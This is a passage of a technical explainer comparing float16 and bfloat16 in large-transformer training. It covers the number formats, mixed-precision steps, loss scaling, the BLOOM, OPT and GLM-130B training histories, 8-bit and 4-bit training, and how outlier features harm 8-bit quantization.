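# Bfloat16 and float16 in training large transformers: range, rounding and outlier features

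## How float16 and bfloat16 store numbers, and where training uses them

Float16 and bfloat16 are floating-point formats that store a number in 16 bits. Like scientific notation, they combine a short string of significant digits with a power that sets the scale. Bfloat16 uses more bits for the scale and fewer for the digits than float16, so it covers a far wider range of magnitudes but separates nearby numbers less finely.

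Engineers once trained neural networks almost entirely in float32, a 32-bit format. Using 16 bits instead halves the memory traffic, and chips can multiply shorter numbers faster. According to *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), float16 arithmetic throughput on graphics processors of the time was two to eight times that of float32. Float16 was the obvious candidate because the IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the floating-point standard, had added it as a storage format in 2008, and chipmakers had later built arithmetic units for it.

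Bfloat16 (the b stands for "brain") came from Google Brain, Google's AI research group. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the training systems DistBelief and TensorFlow, where it reduced traffic between machines. Google's TPU chips and later Nvidia's A100 added hardware support for it. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for 16-bit training.

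### Sign, exponent and fraction

A number in any of these formats has three fields. The sign bit s is 0 for positive and 1 for negative. The exponent field E is a whole number that picks a power of two, and the fraction field F, also a whole number, fills in the digits. With p fraction bits, the value is

value = (−1)^s × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + F / 2^p)

The bias is a constant, 15 in float16 and 127 in bfloat16 and float32, that lets an unsigned exponent field represent negative powers of 2. The 1 inside the bracket is not stored, because a binary number in this form always starts with 1. Some texts therefore count 11 significant bits in float16 and 8 in bfloat16, one more than each format's fraction field holds.

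The float16 value nearest to one third has E = 13 and F = 341, which gives 2^-2 × (1 + 341/1024), or about 0.33325. The nearest bfloat16 value has E = 125 and F = 43, which gives 2^-2 × (1 + 43/128), or about 0.33398. The float16 value is off by 0.00008 and the bfloat16 value by 0.00065, eight times as much.

Two exponent patterns have special meanings. One of them, an exponent field of all ones, marks either infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Hardware normally writes infinity when a result is too large for the format (overflow), and NaN when an operation is undefined, such as infinity minus infinity. Nearly everything computed from a NaN is also NaN, so a single overflow can ruin a training step.

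An exponent field of all zeros marks zero and the subnormal numbers. These have no implicit leading 1, and their value is (−1)^s × 2^(1 − bias) × F / 2^p. Subnormals are evenly spaced between zero and the smallest normal number, so precision decreases gradually toward zero. In float16 they are 2^-24 apart, which is very coarse for the smallest values. For example, the nearest float16 value to 10^-7 is about 1.19 × 10^-7, an error of 19%.

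| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Smallest subnormal value | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 2^-14 ≈ 6.10 × 10^-5 | 2^-24 ≈ 5.96 × 10^-8 | 2^-10 ≈ 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | ≈ 3.39 × 10^38 | 2^-126 ≈ 1.18 × 10^-38 | 2^-133 ≈ 9.18 × 10^-41, where supported | 2^-7 ≈ 0.0078 |
| float32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | ≈ 3.40 × 10^38 | 2^-126 ≈ 1.18 × 10^-38 | 2^-149 ≈ 1.40 × 10^-45 | 2^-23 ≈ 0.00000012 |

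Hardware differs in whether it supports bfloat16 subnormals. The numerical analyst Nicholas Higham noted in *Half Precision Arithmetic: fp16 Versus bfloat16* (2018) that Intel's version of the format had none. The bfloat16 instructions in *"BF16" Extensions for BFloat16-precision Floating-Point*, a specification for the open processor design RISC-V, support them fully. The difference matters little in training, where a value of 10^-38 is effectively zero.

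Float16 has 1,024 values from each normal power of two up to the next, and bfloat16 has only 128, but bfloat16 covers 254 such intervals and float16 only 30. In both formats the spacing between values doubles at each power of two, so the relative rounding error stays roughly constant for normal numbers, at most about 0.05% in float16 and 0.4% in bfloat16.

A bfloat16 number has the same layout as the first 16 bits of a float32 number. Converting bfloat16 to float32 is therefore exact, because the hardware just appends sixteen zeros. Converting float32 to bfloat16 drops the last sixteen bits and rounds, which almost always leaves the exponent unchanged, though Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) points out that a float32 value at the very top of the range can round up to infinity. Converting float32 to float16 must fit the exponent into five bits, so large values can easily overflow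 and small ones can easily underflow, meaning they round to zero.

The usual rounding rule, round to nearest, picks the closest representable value or, if two are equally close, the one whose last bit is 0. Truncation, which cuts off the extra bits, takes less computation but pushes every value toward zero. Kalamkar and colleagues compared the two on a system that predicts clicks on advertisements. Float32 and bfloat16 with round to nearest both reached a log loss of 0.44372, while bfloat16 with truncation reached 0.44393 (lower is better). The difference of 0.00021 is well under the 0.001 that they say practitioners would reject. A third rule, stochastic rounding, picks the upper or lower neighbour at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

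### Three numbers in both formats

Suppose training produces a gradient of 10^-8. The smallest positive float16 value is about 5.96 × 10^-8, and round to nearest turns positive numbers below half of that, about 2.98 × 10^-8, into zero. Float16 therefore stores the gradient as zero. The nearest bfloat16 value is (1 + 44/128) × 2^-27, or about 1.0012 × 10^-8, an error of roughly 0.1%.

An activation of 70,000 becomes infinity in float16. The largest finite float16 value is 65,504, and anything from 65,520 up rounds to infinity. Bfloat16 stores 70,000 as 70,144, because neighbouring bfloat16 values just above 65,536 are 512 apart. The error is 0.2%, which a network can usually tolerate far better than an infinity.

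Float16 has the advantage when computing 1 + 0.003. Just above 1, float16 values are about 0.00098 apart, so the sum rounds to 1.00293, three steps above 1. The next bfloat16 value after 1 is 1.0078. Since 1.003 is closer to 1, bfloat16 stores exactly 1 and the 0.003 is lost.

### What a transformer computes in training

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. The numbers it learns are called weights and are arranged in large matrices. It uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, from a given text.

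Each token has a vector of activations, often thousands of coordinates long, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. These repeated additions can make values in the residual stream grow with depth. In many trained models, a few coordinates, called outlier features, become far larger than the rest across many tokens and layers.

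Normalization keeps this growth from reaching the matrix products directly. In a common version, the network divides the vector by the square root of its mean squared coordinate before a layer uses it, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text.

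Training then runs backwards through the same computation to find gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation or weight would change the loss. Gradients are often tiny, so the 10^-8 example is realistic.

The optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual choice for transformers is Adam or a close relative. For each weight it stores two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

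m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Apart from a correction for the first steps, it then changes the weight by −η × m / (√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the size of the change depend mostly on η and much less on the size of the gradient.

The second average can be too small for float16. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), a reproduction of the small GPT-2 model, uses the common settings β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, a peak η of 0.0006 and ε = 10^-8. A gradient of 10^-4 is within float16's normal range, but its square is 10^-8, which float16 rounds to zero. Float16 also rounds ε to zero, so an optimizer that kept everything in float16 could divide by zero on an ordinary gradient.

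### One mixed-precision step

Mixed-precision training does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits and keeps the quantities that cannot take it in float32. Narang and colleagues set out the procedure for float16, and bfloat16 training inherited nearly all of it. A typical step today goes like this:

1. The training program holds a float32 copy of every weight, the master weights. It rounds them to 16 bits to make the working copy for this step.
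2. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies 16-bit weights by 16-bit activations. Each output of a matrix product is a sum of many such products, and the chip accumulates that sum in float32. It usually rounds to 16 bits only when it writes the result to memory.
3. The program computes the loss in float32. In float16 training it then normally multiplies the loss by a constant, a trick called loss scaling that lifts small gradients into range.
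4. In the backward pass, the chip computes gradients from the 16-bit weights and the activations it saved earlier, again with float32 sums inside the matrix products. When a step covers several batches, many programs add up the weight gradients in float32 too.
5. The optimizer undoes any loss scaling, updates Adam's averages, and applies the change to the master weights in float32. The next step starts by rounding the new master weights.

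When the second step sums products in float32, each product is exact if it falls within float32's normal range, and rounding begins only with the addition. Two bfloat16 numbers have 8 significant bits each, so their product needs at most 16. Two float16 numbers have 11 each, so their product needs at most 22. Float32 has 24 significant bits, which is enough for either product.

Short formats do the most damage in addition. Higham compared formats by summing the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose true total grows without limit. In bfloat16, the total stops growing at 5.0625 by the 65th term, because bfloat16 values between 4 and 8 lie 1/32 apart and adding anything smaller than 1/64 changes nothing. The total stops at about 7.09 by the 513th term in float16, and at about 15.4 after about two million terms in float32. A matrix product in a large model adds up thousands of terms, enough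 to cause the same problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit inputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits when summing the products of these inputs. In a preliminary test on random matrices with sums of 4,096 terms, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. To fix this, DeepSeek moved the partial sums into float32 registers every 128 terms.

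Master weights are a higher-precision copy of the weights that preserves small updates, many of which would be lost if the program stored the weights only in 16 bits. Narang and colleagues described two ways this loss happens in float16. An update can be too small for the format to represent. In a Mandarin speech model, about 5% of the weight gradients were below 2^-24 even before multiplication by the learning rate. An update can also be representable but too small to change the weight, which can happen once the weight is about 2,048 times larger than the update. Bfloat16 has three fewer fraction bits, so by the same reasoning this can happen once the weight is about 256 times larger.

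They also tested training without the float32 copy. When they updated float16 weights directly, the Mandarin model's accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms. With float32 master weights and float16 forward and backward passes, its accuracy matched the float32 run. They noted that not every network needs the copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar exception for short fine-tuning runs with a large learning rate, where training in bfloat16 alone often works.

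*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter language model through reinforcement learning with float32 master weights. More than 99% of the weights, when rounded to bfloat16, did not change from one step to the next. The master weights still accumulated the small changes, but each bfloat16 copy changed only when its master weight crossed a rounding boundary.

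A typical mixed-precision setup needs 18 bytes per weight: 2 for the 16-bit copy, 4 for the master weight, 4 for a float32 gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages. A run entirely in float32 needs 16. Mixed precision saves memory on the activations, which often take up most of the memory in training, and it makes matrix products faster.

### What usually stays in float32

Besides the master weights and the sums inside matrix products, a few operations usually run in float32. The documentation for PyTorch, the most widely used training library, lists which operations run in each precision on Nvidia's chips (*Automatic Mixed Precision package*, 2025). Matrix multiplications, linear layers and convolutions run in 16 bits, while softmax, layer normalization, the cross-entropy loss, exponentials, logarithms, powers and sums run in float32.

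Float16's limited range explains part of that list. Normalization squares its inputs, and 256 squared is 65,536, which overflows to infinity in float16. The exponential of anything above about 11.1 also overflows. Softmax code generally avoids this by subtracting the largest logit first, but it still has to add up one term per vocabulary entry, often more than 100,000 terms, most of them tiny. Rounding can again leave the total stuck, and this problem is worse in bfloat16 than in float16.

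Matrix products account for most of the arithmetic, so faster 16-bit computation helps most there. In normalization and softmax, the chip spends most of its time moving data, and Narang and colleagues found that reading and writing 16-bit values while computing in float32 did not slow training.

Current large models make small changes to this recipe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Reflection AI's Beam, a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks. Beam's weights and activations are mostly bfloat16, but the master weights, the optimizer's averages, the router and the whole residual stream are float32. The output head stayed in bfloat16 through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, with no sign of instability. For reinforcement learning,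 where the model generates answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, the team switched the head to float32. This helped reduce the training-inference mismatch, the gap between the probabilities that the generation and training software compute from the same weights.

DeepSeek's engineers ran most matrix products on 8-bit inputs but kept the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output head, normalization and attention in bfloat16 or float32. They also stored Adam's two averages in bfloat16 and saw no measurable harm, while keeping the master weights and accumulated gradients in float32. Float16 would have been riskier for those averages because it rounds a squared gradient of 10^-8 to zero.

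Even a "bfloat16 run" uses a good deal of float32, in places where engineers have found 16 bits too few. The values kept in 16 bits are mainly the inputs and outputs of the large matrix products, where the choice of format matters. Float16 can turn a large activation into infinity or a small gradient into zero. Bfloat16 rarely does either, but it rounds every value eight times as coarsely. Qi and colleagues argue that wide range helps in pretraining, while the scale of the weights and activations is still changing, and that finer precision matters more in reinforcement learning, once that scale has settled.

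## The case for range: why large models are trained in bfloat16

Most teams that train large language models use bfloat16 because they expect coarse rounding to harm training far less than values that underflow to zero or overflow to infinity. The gradients and activations in a single training step can differ in size by many powers of ten. Bfloat16 can represent nearly all of them, while float16 turns some of the smallest into zero and some of the largest into infinity.

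The engineers who trained BLOOM, an open model of 176 billion parameters from 2022, wrote in Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* that training "huge LLM models in FP16 is a no-no." They compared training to a stumbling walk. Each step follows a gradient from a small sample of the data, so its direction is only roughly right, and later steps correct the error. Rounding to bfloat16 adds a little more of this error. But underflow stops a weight from learning if its gradients are always small enough to become zero, and overflow can end the whole run if an infinity reaches the optimizer.

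Kalamkar and colleagues added that bfloat16 is more convenient. It has almost the same range as float32, so a team can move a working float32 setup to it without retuning, while float16 requires tuning at least one new setting. Bfloat16 multipliers are also smaller and use less power because they handle 8 significant bits instead of 11.

### What the early experiments measured

Early evidence that float16's range is too narrow for some gradients came from Narang and colleagues, who recorded the activation gradients of an object detector, Multibox SSD, while it trained in float32. About 67% of the values were exactly zero. Many of the others were below the smallest positive number float16 can hold. For example, 2% of the values lay between 2^-34 and 2^-32, at least 256 times too small. Much of the upper part of float16's range went unused.

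The detector diverged in float16. Multiplying the loss by 8, which makes every gradient 8 times larger, fixed this, and the detector reached a mean average precision of 77.1%, against 76.9% in float32. A factor of 8 rescues only gradients down to about 2^-27, which suggests that, of the many tiny gradients float16 was losing, only those in the top three powers of two mattered for this model.

Other networks, none of them transformers, differed in whether they needed scaling. Six image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, matched float32 without it. A second object detector, Faster R-CNN, lost half a percentage point without scaling and recovered it with scaling. The language model bigLSTM followed its float32 curve for 300,000 iterations before it diverged, so a shorter test would have missed the failure. A scaling factor of 128 prevented the divergence.

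Two years later, Kalamkar and colleagues at Intel and Facebook compared bfloat16 with float32. They had almost no bfloat16 hardware, so they mostly emulated the format by rounding the inputs of float32 operations. They used no loss scaling and changed no training settings.

| Model and task | Measure | float32 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image classification | top-1 accuracy | 57.4% | 57.2% |
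| ResNet-50, image classification | top-1 accuracy | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| GNMT, German to English | BLEU | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| GNMT, Vietnamese to English | BLEU | 17.1 | 18.3 |
| DC-GAN, generating faces | inception score | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| SR-GAN, sharpening images | signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | 26.17 | 26.14 |
| Recommender, predicting ad clicks | log loss (lower is better) | 0.12520 | 0.12520 |

This is good evidence that seven fraction bits are enough for these networks, as long as the master weights stay in float32. It is weaker evidence for choosing bfloat16 over float16, because the team ran no float16 experiments and took the need for loss scaling from earlier work. The team also didn't test any transformers. GNMT, Google's translation system, is a recurrent network with attention.

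### How dynamic loss scaling works

Loss scaling relies on the chain rule. If the program multiplies the loss by a factor S, every gradient in the backward pass comes out S times larger, and the program can divide by S again in float32 before the optimizer uses the result. Narang and colleagues chose constant factors, from 8 to about 32,000. The right factor depends on the largest gradient, though, and that changes during training. They therefore suggested adjusting S automatically, and this became the usual method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets it out roughly as follows:

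1. Multiply the loss by S, which might start at 2^15, or 32,768.
2. Run the backward pass in float16.
3. Divide the weight gradients by S and check them for infinities and NaNs.
4. If there are any, skip the update and reduce S, typically by half.
5. If there are none, update the weights. After N clean steps in a row, increase S, typically by doubling it.

With S at 32,768, the gradient of 10^-8 that float16 stores as zero becomes about 0.00033, well within float16's normal range. After division by S, the optimizer receives very nearly 10^-8. Scaling also lowers the largest gradient that fits to 65,504 / 32,768, or just under 2.

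Suppose S is 32,768 and an unusual batch produces a gradient of 3. The scaled gradient is 98,304, which overflows to infinity, so the program discards the whole batch's gradients and halves S to 16,384. A gradient of 3 now becomes 49,152, which fits, and a gradient of 10^-8 becomes about 0.00016, which float16 can still represent. If N is 2,000, the program doubles S again after that many steps without an overflow, and the gradients may soon overflow again.

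Each skipped step wastes a complete forward and backward pass on every chip. The check also forces the chips to coordinate. In a large run each chip may hold the gradients for only some of the weights, so an infinity can appear on one chip and nowhere else. If that chip skipped the update while the others went ahead, the parts of the model would no longer belong to the same step. All the chips therefore have to exchange their results before any of them updates its weights. The message is tiny, but everyone waits for the slowest chip. (Many bfloat16 runs wait at the same point anyway, to compute the overall size of the gradient for clipping, which caps it.)

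Narang and colleagues saw no downside to a very large scaling factor S short of overflow, whereas *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019) warns that an unnecessarily large factor increases the absolute rounding error. For ordinary float16 numbers and a power-of-two factor, Narang and colleagues are right, because dividing by S reduces the error by the same factor.

Loss scaling has two more serious limits. First, it shifts the gradients relative to float16's range but doesn't widen that range. Float16 covers about 40 powers of two from its smallest subnormal to its largest finite value, and if the gradients of one step spread over more than that, every choice of S loses some of them. Second, it does nothing for the forward pass, because the program scales the loss after computing the activations. An activation of 70,000 becomes infinity in float16 whatever S is. The program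 then detects non-finite gradients, halves S and tries again, perhaps with the same result. Fifteen failures in a row reduce S from 2^15 to 1, and below 1 the scaling pushes small gradients closer to zero.

### BigScience's two runs

The best-known evidence for bfloat16 comes from BigScience, the open research collaboration that built BLOOM. Its engineers first tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's V100 chips, which had fast circuits for float16 but not for bfloat16, so getting 16-bit speed required float16. According to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Nvidia introduced bfloat16 support with the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, and has kept it in every generation since.

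The 104B model's loss kept spiking and did not recover with more training. When the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the run usually failed again. BigScience reported in the preprint *BLOOM* (2022) that changing Adam's averaging constants, weight decay and gradient clipping did not help. Adding a normalization step right after the embedding helped considerably, but it made the model somewhat worse at tasks it had seen no examples of. After several months, Hugging Face's engineers considered the effort a complete failure.

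BigScience then got access to A100s and trained the 176B model in bfloat16 mixed precision. The run took about three and a half months on 384 chips and covered 366 billion tokens. Its loss spiked once, and the model quickly recovered. In the journal version, *BLOOM* (2024), BigScience wrote that bfloat16 "proved to solve the instability problem", but only hypothesized that float16 overflow had caused the earlier failures.

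BigScience trained the five smaller BLOOM models, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, in float16 on 341 billion tokens each. Whatever went wrong at 104 billion parameters did not prevent training at these smaller sizes.

### OPT-175B and GLM-130B

Two other teams finished training models of more than 100 billion parameters in float16 at around the same time, both on A100s that could have run bfloat16.

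Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s with float16 weights, Adam's averages in float32 and dynamic loss scaling (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). To average gradients across the chips, Meta had to sum them and divide by 992. Dividing before the sum risked underflow and dividing after it risked overflow, so they divided by the square root of 992, about 31.5, both before and after.

The loss diverged repeatedly, and this tended to happen when S collapsed toward zero and the last layer's activations spiked in size. The team responded by going back to a checkpoint, lowering the learning rate and continuing. They picked checkpoints where S was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank. Early in training they also tightened gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. Resetting S rescued only some runs. When they switched from Adam to plain gradient descent, progress stalled.

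This pattern fits how loss scaling works. Growing activations tend to bring larger gradients, so S has to fall, and small gradients then start to underflow to zero. The correlation doesn't establish what started the instability. A learning rate that was too high could have made the activations grow in any format, and float16 would then have turned a minor instability into a failure.

In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) chose float16 because bfloat16 used about 15% more memory in their tests, where it accumulated gradients in float32, and because they wanted people with older chips such as the V100 to be able to use the model. The choice led to months of work and more than 30 failed trials at this scale. Loss spikes became more frequent as training went on. Some passed by themselves, while others ended in NaN.

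They traced the trouble to several sources. In the usual transformer design, values in the residual stream grew extremely large in the deeper layers. They switched to DeepNorm, which normalizes the stream after every layer's addition:

x ← LayerNorm(αx + f(x)), with α = √(2N)

Here f is the layer's update and N is the number of layers. GLM-130B has 70 layers, so α is about 11.8. Each layer's update is small compared with the stream it is added to, and the normalization keeps the stream bounded.

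Attention scores also outgrew float16's range. One published fix, which subtracts the largest value during the attention computation, failed to prevent divergence. The remedy that worked best acted somewhere else entirely. Zeng and colleagues noticed that a collapse usually came a few steps after a spike in the size of the gradient, and that the spikes usually started in the embedding layer. They therefore replaced each embedding e in the forward pass with

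αe + (1 − α) × stop(e)

where stop(e) has the same value as e but passes no gradient back (this α is a separate constant, which they set to 0.1). The sum is still e, so the model computes the same thing, but the embedding receives only a tenth of its gradient. This removed most of the spikes. The final run diverged three times, late in training, and shrinking the embedding gradient further brought it back each time. The finished model, trained on 400 billion tokens, beat GPT-3 on a wide range of English benchmarks.

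### How much of the credit belongs to the format

BigScience changed more than the number format between its two runs, so comparing them does not isolate the format's effect. The 176B model also differed in size, ran on different chips and kept the extra normalization after the embedding. BigScience acknowledged that bfloat16 might have made that normalization unnecessary, but did not train a large model without it to find out.

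Initialization was another big factor, as Bekman and Foreman (2024) explain in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*. By default, the training software drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The 104B runs could not get past their first few thousand iterations until the team realized that this was far too large. For BLOOM they used √(1/(3 × 14,336)), or about 0.0048, where 14,336 is the width of the residual stream. Stas Bekman, BLOOM's lead training engineer, thinks this was one of the crucial reasons BLOOM trained smoothly.

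A random square matrix with standard deviation σ and n columns multiplies the typical size of a vector by roughly σ√n. At BLOOM's width, the default σ would have multiplied it by 2.4, while the smaller σ multiplies it by 0.58. An attention score depends on two such matrices, one for queries and one for keys, so the initial scores would have been about 17 times larger with the default than with the smaller value. Some of the benefit of a small initialization may therefore come from keeping numbers well below float16's maximum, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

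Bfloat16 still deserves some of the credit. The team found the initialization problem during the 104B experiments, and fixing it got those runs past their early failures, but the effort failed in float16 even with good initialization.

The 104B project also had an overflow problem in attention caused by float16's short range. Attention computes a query-key product and divides it by the square root of the head size. With BLOOM's head size of 128, the divisor is about 11.3. In float16, a product of 100,000 becomes infinity before it can be divided to give 8,839. Corby Rosset proposed scaling the queries and keys before multiplying them, which gives the same answer without the overflow. The problem would not have occurred in bfloat16, but the fix takes only a few lines of code.

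Comparing BLOOM with OPT-175B raises similar difficulties. The two models are almost the same size, but OPT's peak learning rate was 0.00012, twice BLOOM's, and lowering the learning rate was what allowed OPT's training to recover. Zhang and colleagues had also dropped parts of one dataset because they seemed to cause gradient spikes in a model with only 1.3 billion parameters.

Bfloat16 runs can be unstable too. Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in bfloat16, and its loss spiked about 20 times despite gradient clipping (*BloombergGPT*, 2023). Google's team never found the cause. They restarted from earlier checkpoints and skipped the batches around the spikes. DeepMind also used bfloat16 to train Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and lowered the clipping threshold from 1 to 0.25 to keep it stable (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021).

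No one in this group trained the same model to the end in both formats, so the evidence supports only a narrower conclusion. In float16, growing activations can overflow, and growing gradients can push the loss scale so low that small gradients round to zero. Bfloat16 removes both problems but not the cause of the growth.

### The reply: loss scaling usually works

One argument for float16 is that loss scaling is a mature method that libraries apply automatically. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) reports that float16 mixed precision typically reaches the same loss as float32 on ordinary models. BLOOM's smaller versions support this, and OPT-175B and GLM-130B show that it can work even above 100 billion parameters. Nvidia's NeMo training software still offers float16, an option that *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on a family of Turkish legal models, describes as compatible with all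 graphics processors but possibly less stable.

OPT and GLM show that float16 can train large models, but they are weaker support for choosing it for an expensive new pretraining run. Both runs finished because their teams watched them closely, restarted them and redesigned parts of the model. On a chip that supports both formats, a team that chooses bfloat16 avoids loss scaling and one common cause of failure. It gives up three fraction bits, but this did no visible harm in the experiments from 2019. The case for bfloat16 could be weaker where those bits matter more, or where the numbers stay well inside float16's range.

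### What large models train in now

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) notes that bfloat16 is still the default 16-bit format for pretraining. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano in bfloat16 on 25 trillion tokens, and Reflection AI's Beam also mostly uses it. Bfloat16's main competitors are now 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which are even faster. In runs that use those formats, bfloat16 has become the safe choice for the parts that don't work with fewer bits.

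In a typical 8-bit training run, only the inputs to the large matrix products are in 8 bits. *M+Adam* (2026) describes how this usually works. Activations, outputs and gradients are stored in bfloat16, the software converts them to 8 bits just before a matrix product, and the chip sums in float32 and returns bfloat16. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers used 8-bit products from the first step, for 72% of the computation. In matched tests at five model sizes, the validation loss was 0.003 to 0.004 higher than in bfloat16, and at 1.7 billion parameters training ran 1.36 times as fast.

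Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores each number in 4 bits, with one for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. The only values it can represent are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. The range comes from shared scale factors. Every block of 16 numbers has its own 8-bit scale, and the whole tensor has another in float32. This is the same idea as loss scaling, applied to each block separately.

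Small numbers in a block can still underflow. If the largest number in a block is 0.0012, the scale is about 0.0002, so that 6 × 0.0002 gives 0.0012. The smallest nonzero value is then 0.0001, and round to nearest turns anything below 0.00005 into zero. In general, a number becomes zero if it is less than about 1/24 of the largest in its block. Nvidia rounds gradients stochastically, which keeps some of the small ones from becoming zero.

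Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens this way. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia lists the parts it kept out of NVFP4:

| Part of the model | Format | Nvidia's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15% of the network | bfloat16 | stability at large scale |
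| Query, key, value and output projections in attention | bfloat16 | the model has few attention layers, so they need to be accurate |
| Projections into and out of the experts' smaller space | bfloat16 | almost no effect on speed |
| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | bfloat16 | protects that ability |
| Output projections of Mamba layers | MXFP8, an 8-bit format with block scales | too many values became zero in NVFP4 |
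| Embeddings | bfloat16 | none given |

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that up to 40% of the values in the Nano model's Mamba projections underflowed to zero in NVFP4.

By the end of the Super run, 7% of all parameters also had weight gradients of exactly zero. Nvidia then trained two copies of Nano for a trillion tokens each and found about three times as many zero gradients in the NVFP4 copy as in the bfloat16 one. When the engineers switched a partly trained NVFP4 model back to bfloat16, the number of zero gradients returned to normal. Many of the gradients in the bfloat16 model were smaller than 10^-12, which is roughly the size below which float16 would round them to zero even with a loss scale of 32,768.

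Nvidia trained the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. It also took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each in bfloat16 for 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the loss of these bfloat16 runs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also reports that training diverged at one point, and that switching to bfloat16 from the 16-trillion-token checkpoint did not prevent it. The extra range did not help, although the weights at that checkpoint had already been trained in NVFP4 for 16 trillion tokens.

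Attention is harder to move to 4 bits. In simulated 4-bit training, *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) uses NVFP4 for the query-key product but keeps bfloat16 for the product of the attention weights and value vectors, and for two related products in the backward pass. Quantizing the attention-value product, or one of those backward products, caused much larger errors.

In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested lower precision separately in the forward and backward passes of a model with 430 million parameters. Using NVFP4 only in the backward pass raised the loss by 0.32% to 0.72% over bfloat16, depending on the method. Using it only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94% to 1.22%. The best recipe with 4 bits in both passes raised it by 1.07%. From experiments on models of up to 910 million parameters, they predict that the best precision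 rises with the compute budget, so the case for keeping some layers above 4 bits would be strongest for the largest runs.

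## The case that float16 training produces outlier features

Another argument against float16 is that training in it may make the finished model harder to quantize. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found that language models trained in float16 lost more accuracy when converted to 8-bit integers than models trained in bfloat16. They linked this to outlier features, the few coordinates whose values grow far larger than the rest. If they are right, float16 can harm the finished model even when training never diverges.

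### How one large value spoils 8-bit quantization

Post-training quantization represents a trained model's numbers with fewer bits, without retraining it. Going from 16 bits to 8 shrinks the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model from 350 gigabytes to 175. If the activations are 8-bit integers too, the chip can also use its faster integer circuits for the matrix products.

The most common method stretches a set of numbers to fill the 255 integers from −127 to 127. For a vector x, the program computes

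s = 127 / max|x|

q = round(s × x)

Absmax quantization stores the integers q along with a scale s, and recovers approximate values as q / s. The levels are evenly spaced, 1/s apart, and the largest number in the vector determines s, so that number sets the precision of all the others.

For example, five activations might be 0.21, −0.18, 0.25, −0.15 and 0.19. The largest is 0.25, so s is 508 and the levels are about 0.002 apart. The program stores 107, −91, 127, −76 and 97, which convert back to within 0.001 of the original values.

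Adding a sixth activation of 60 lowers the scale s to about 2.12 and puts the levels 0.47 apart. The five small activations become 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which convert back to 0, 0, 0.47, 0 and 0, so four are lost and the other nearly doubles. The value of 60 uses level 127, the small values share levels 0 and 1, and the other 252 levels are unused.

Real systems use many scales. Vector-wise quantization gives each token's activation vector and each column of the weight matrix its own scale. Each output is the dot product of one token's vector and one weight column, so the chip can add up the integer products and then divide by both scales. With separate scales, a large activation reduces precision only for its own token.

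Giving each vector its own scale doesn't help when the same coordinate is large for almost every token, because every vector then contains a large value such as 60. Giving each coordinate its own scale would solve that, but the terms in the sum would then have different scales, so the program couldn't divide out a single scale at the end.

Integer formats are particularly vulnerable to outliers because their levels are evenly spaced. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) points out that floating-point formats cope much better because their levels are closer together near zero. In the example above, an 8-bit float with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits would store 0.21 as about 0.218, even with the 60 in the same vector.

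### Outlier features and LLM.int8()

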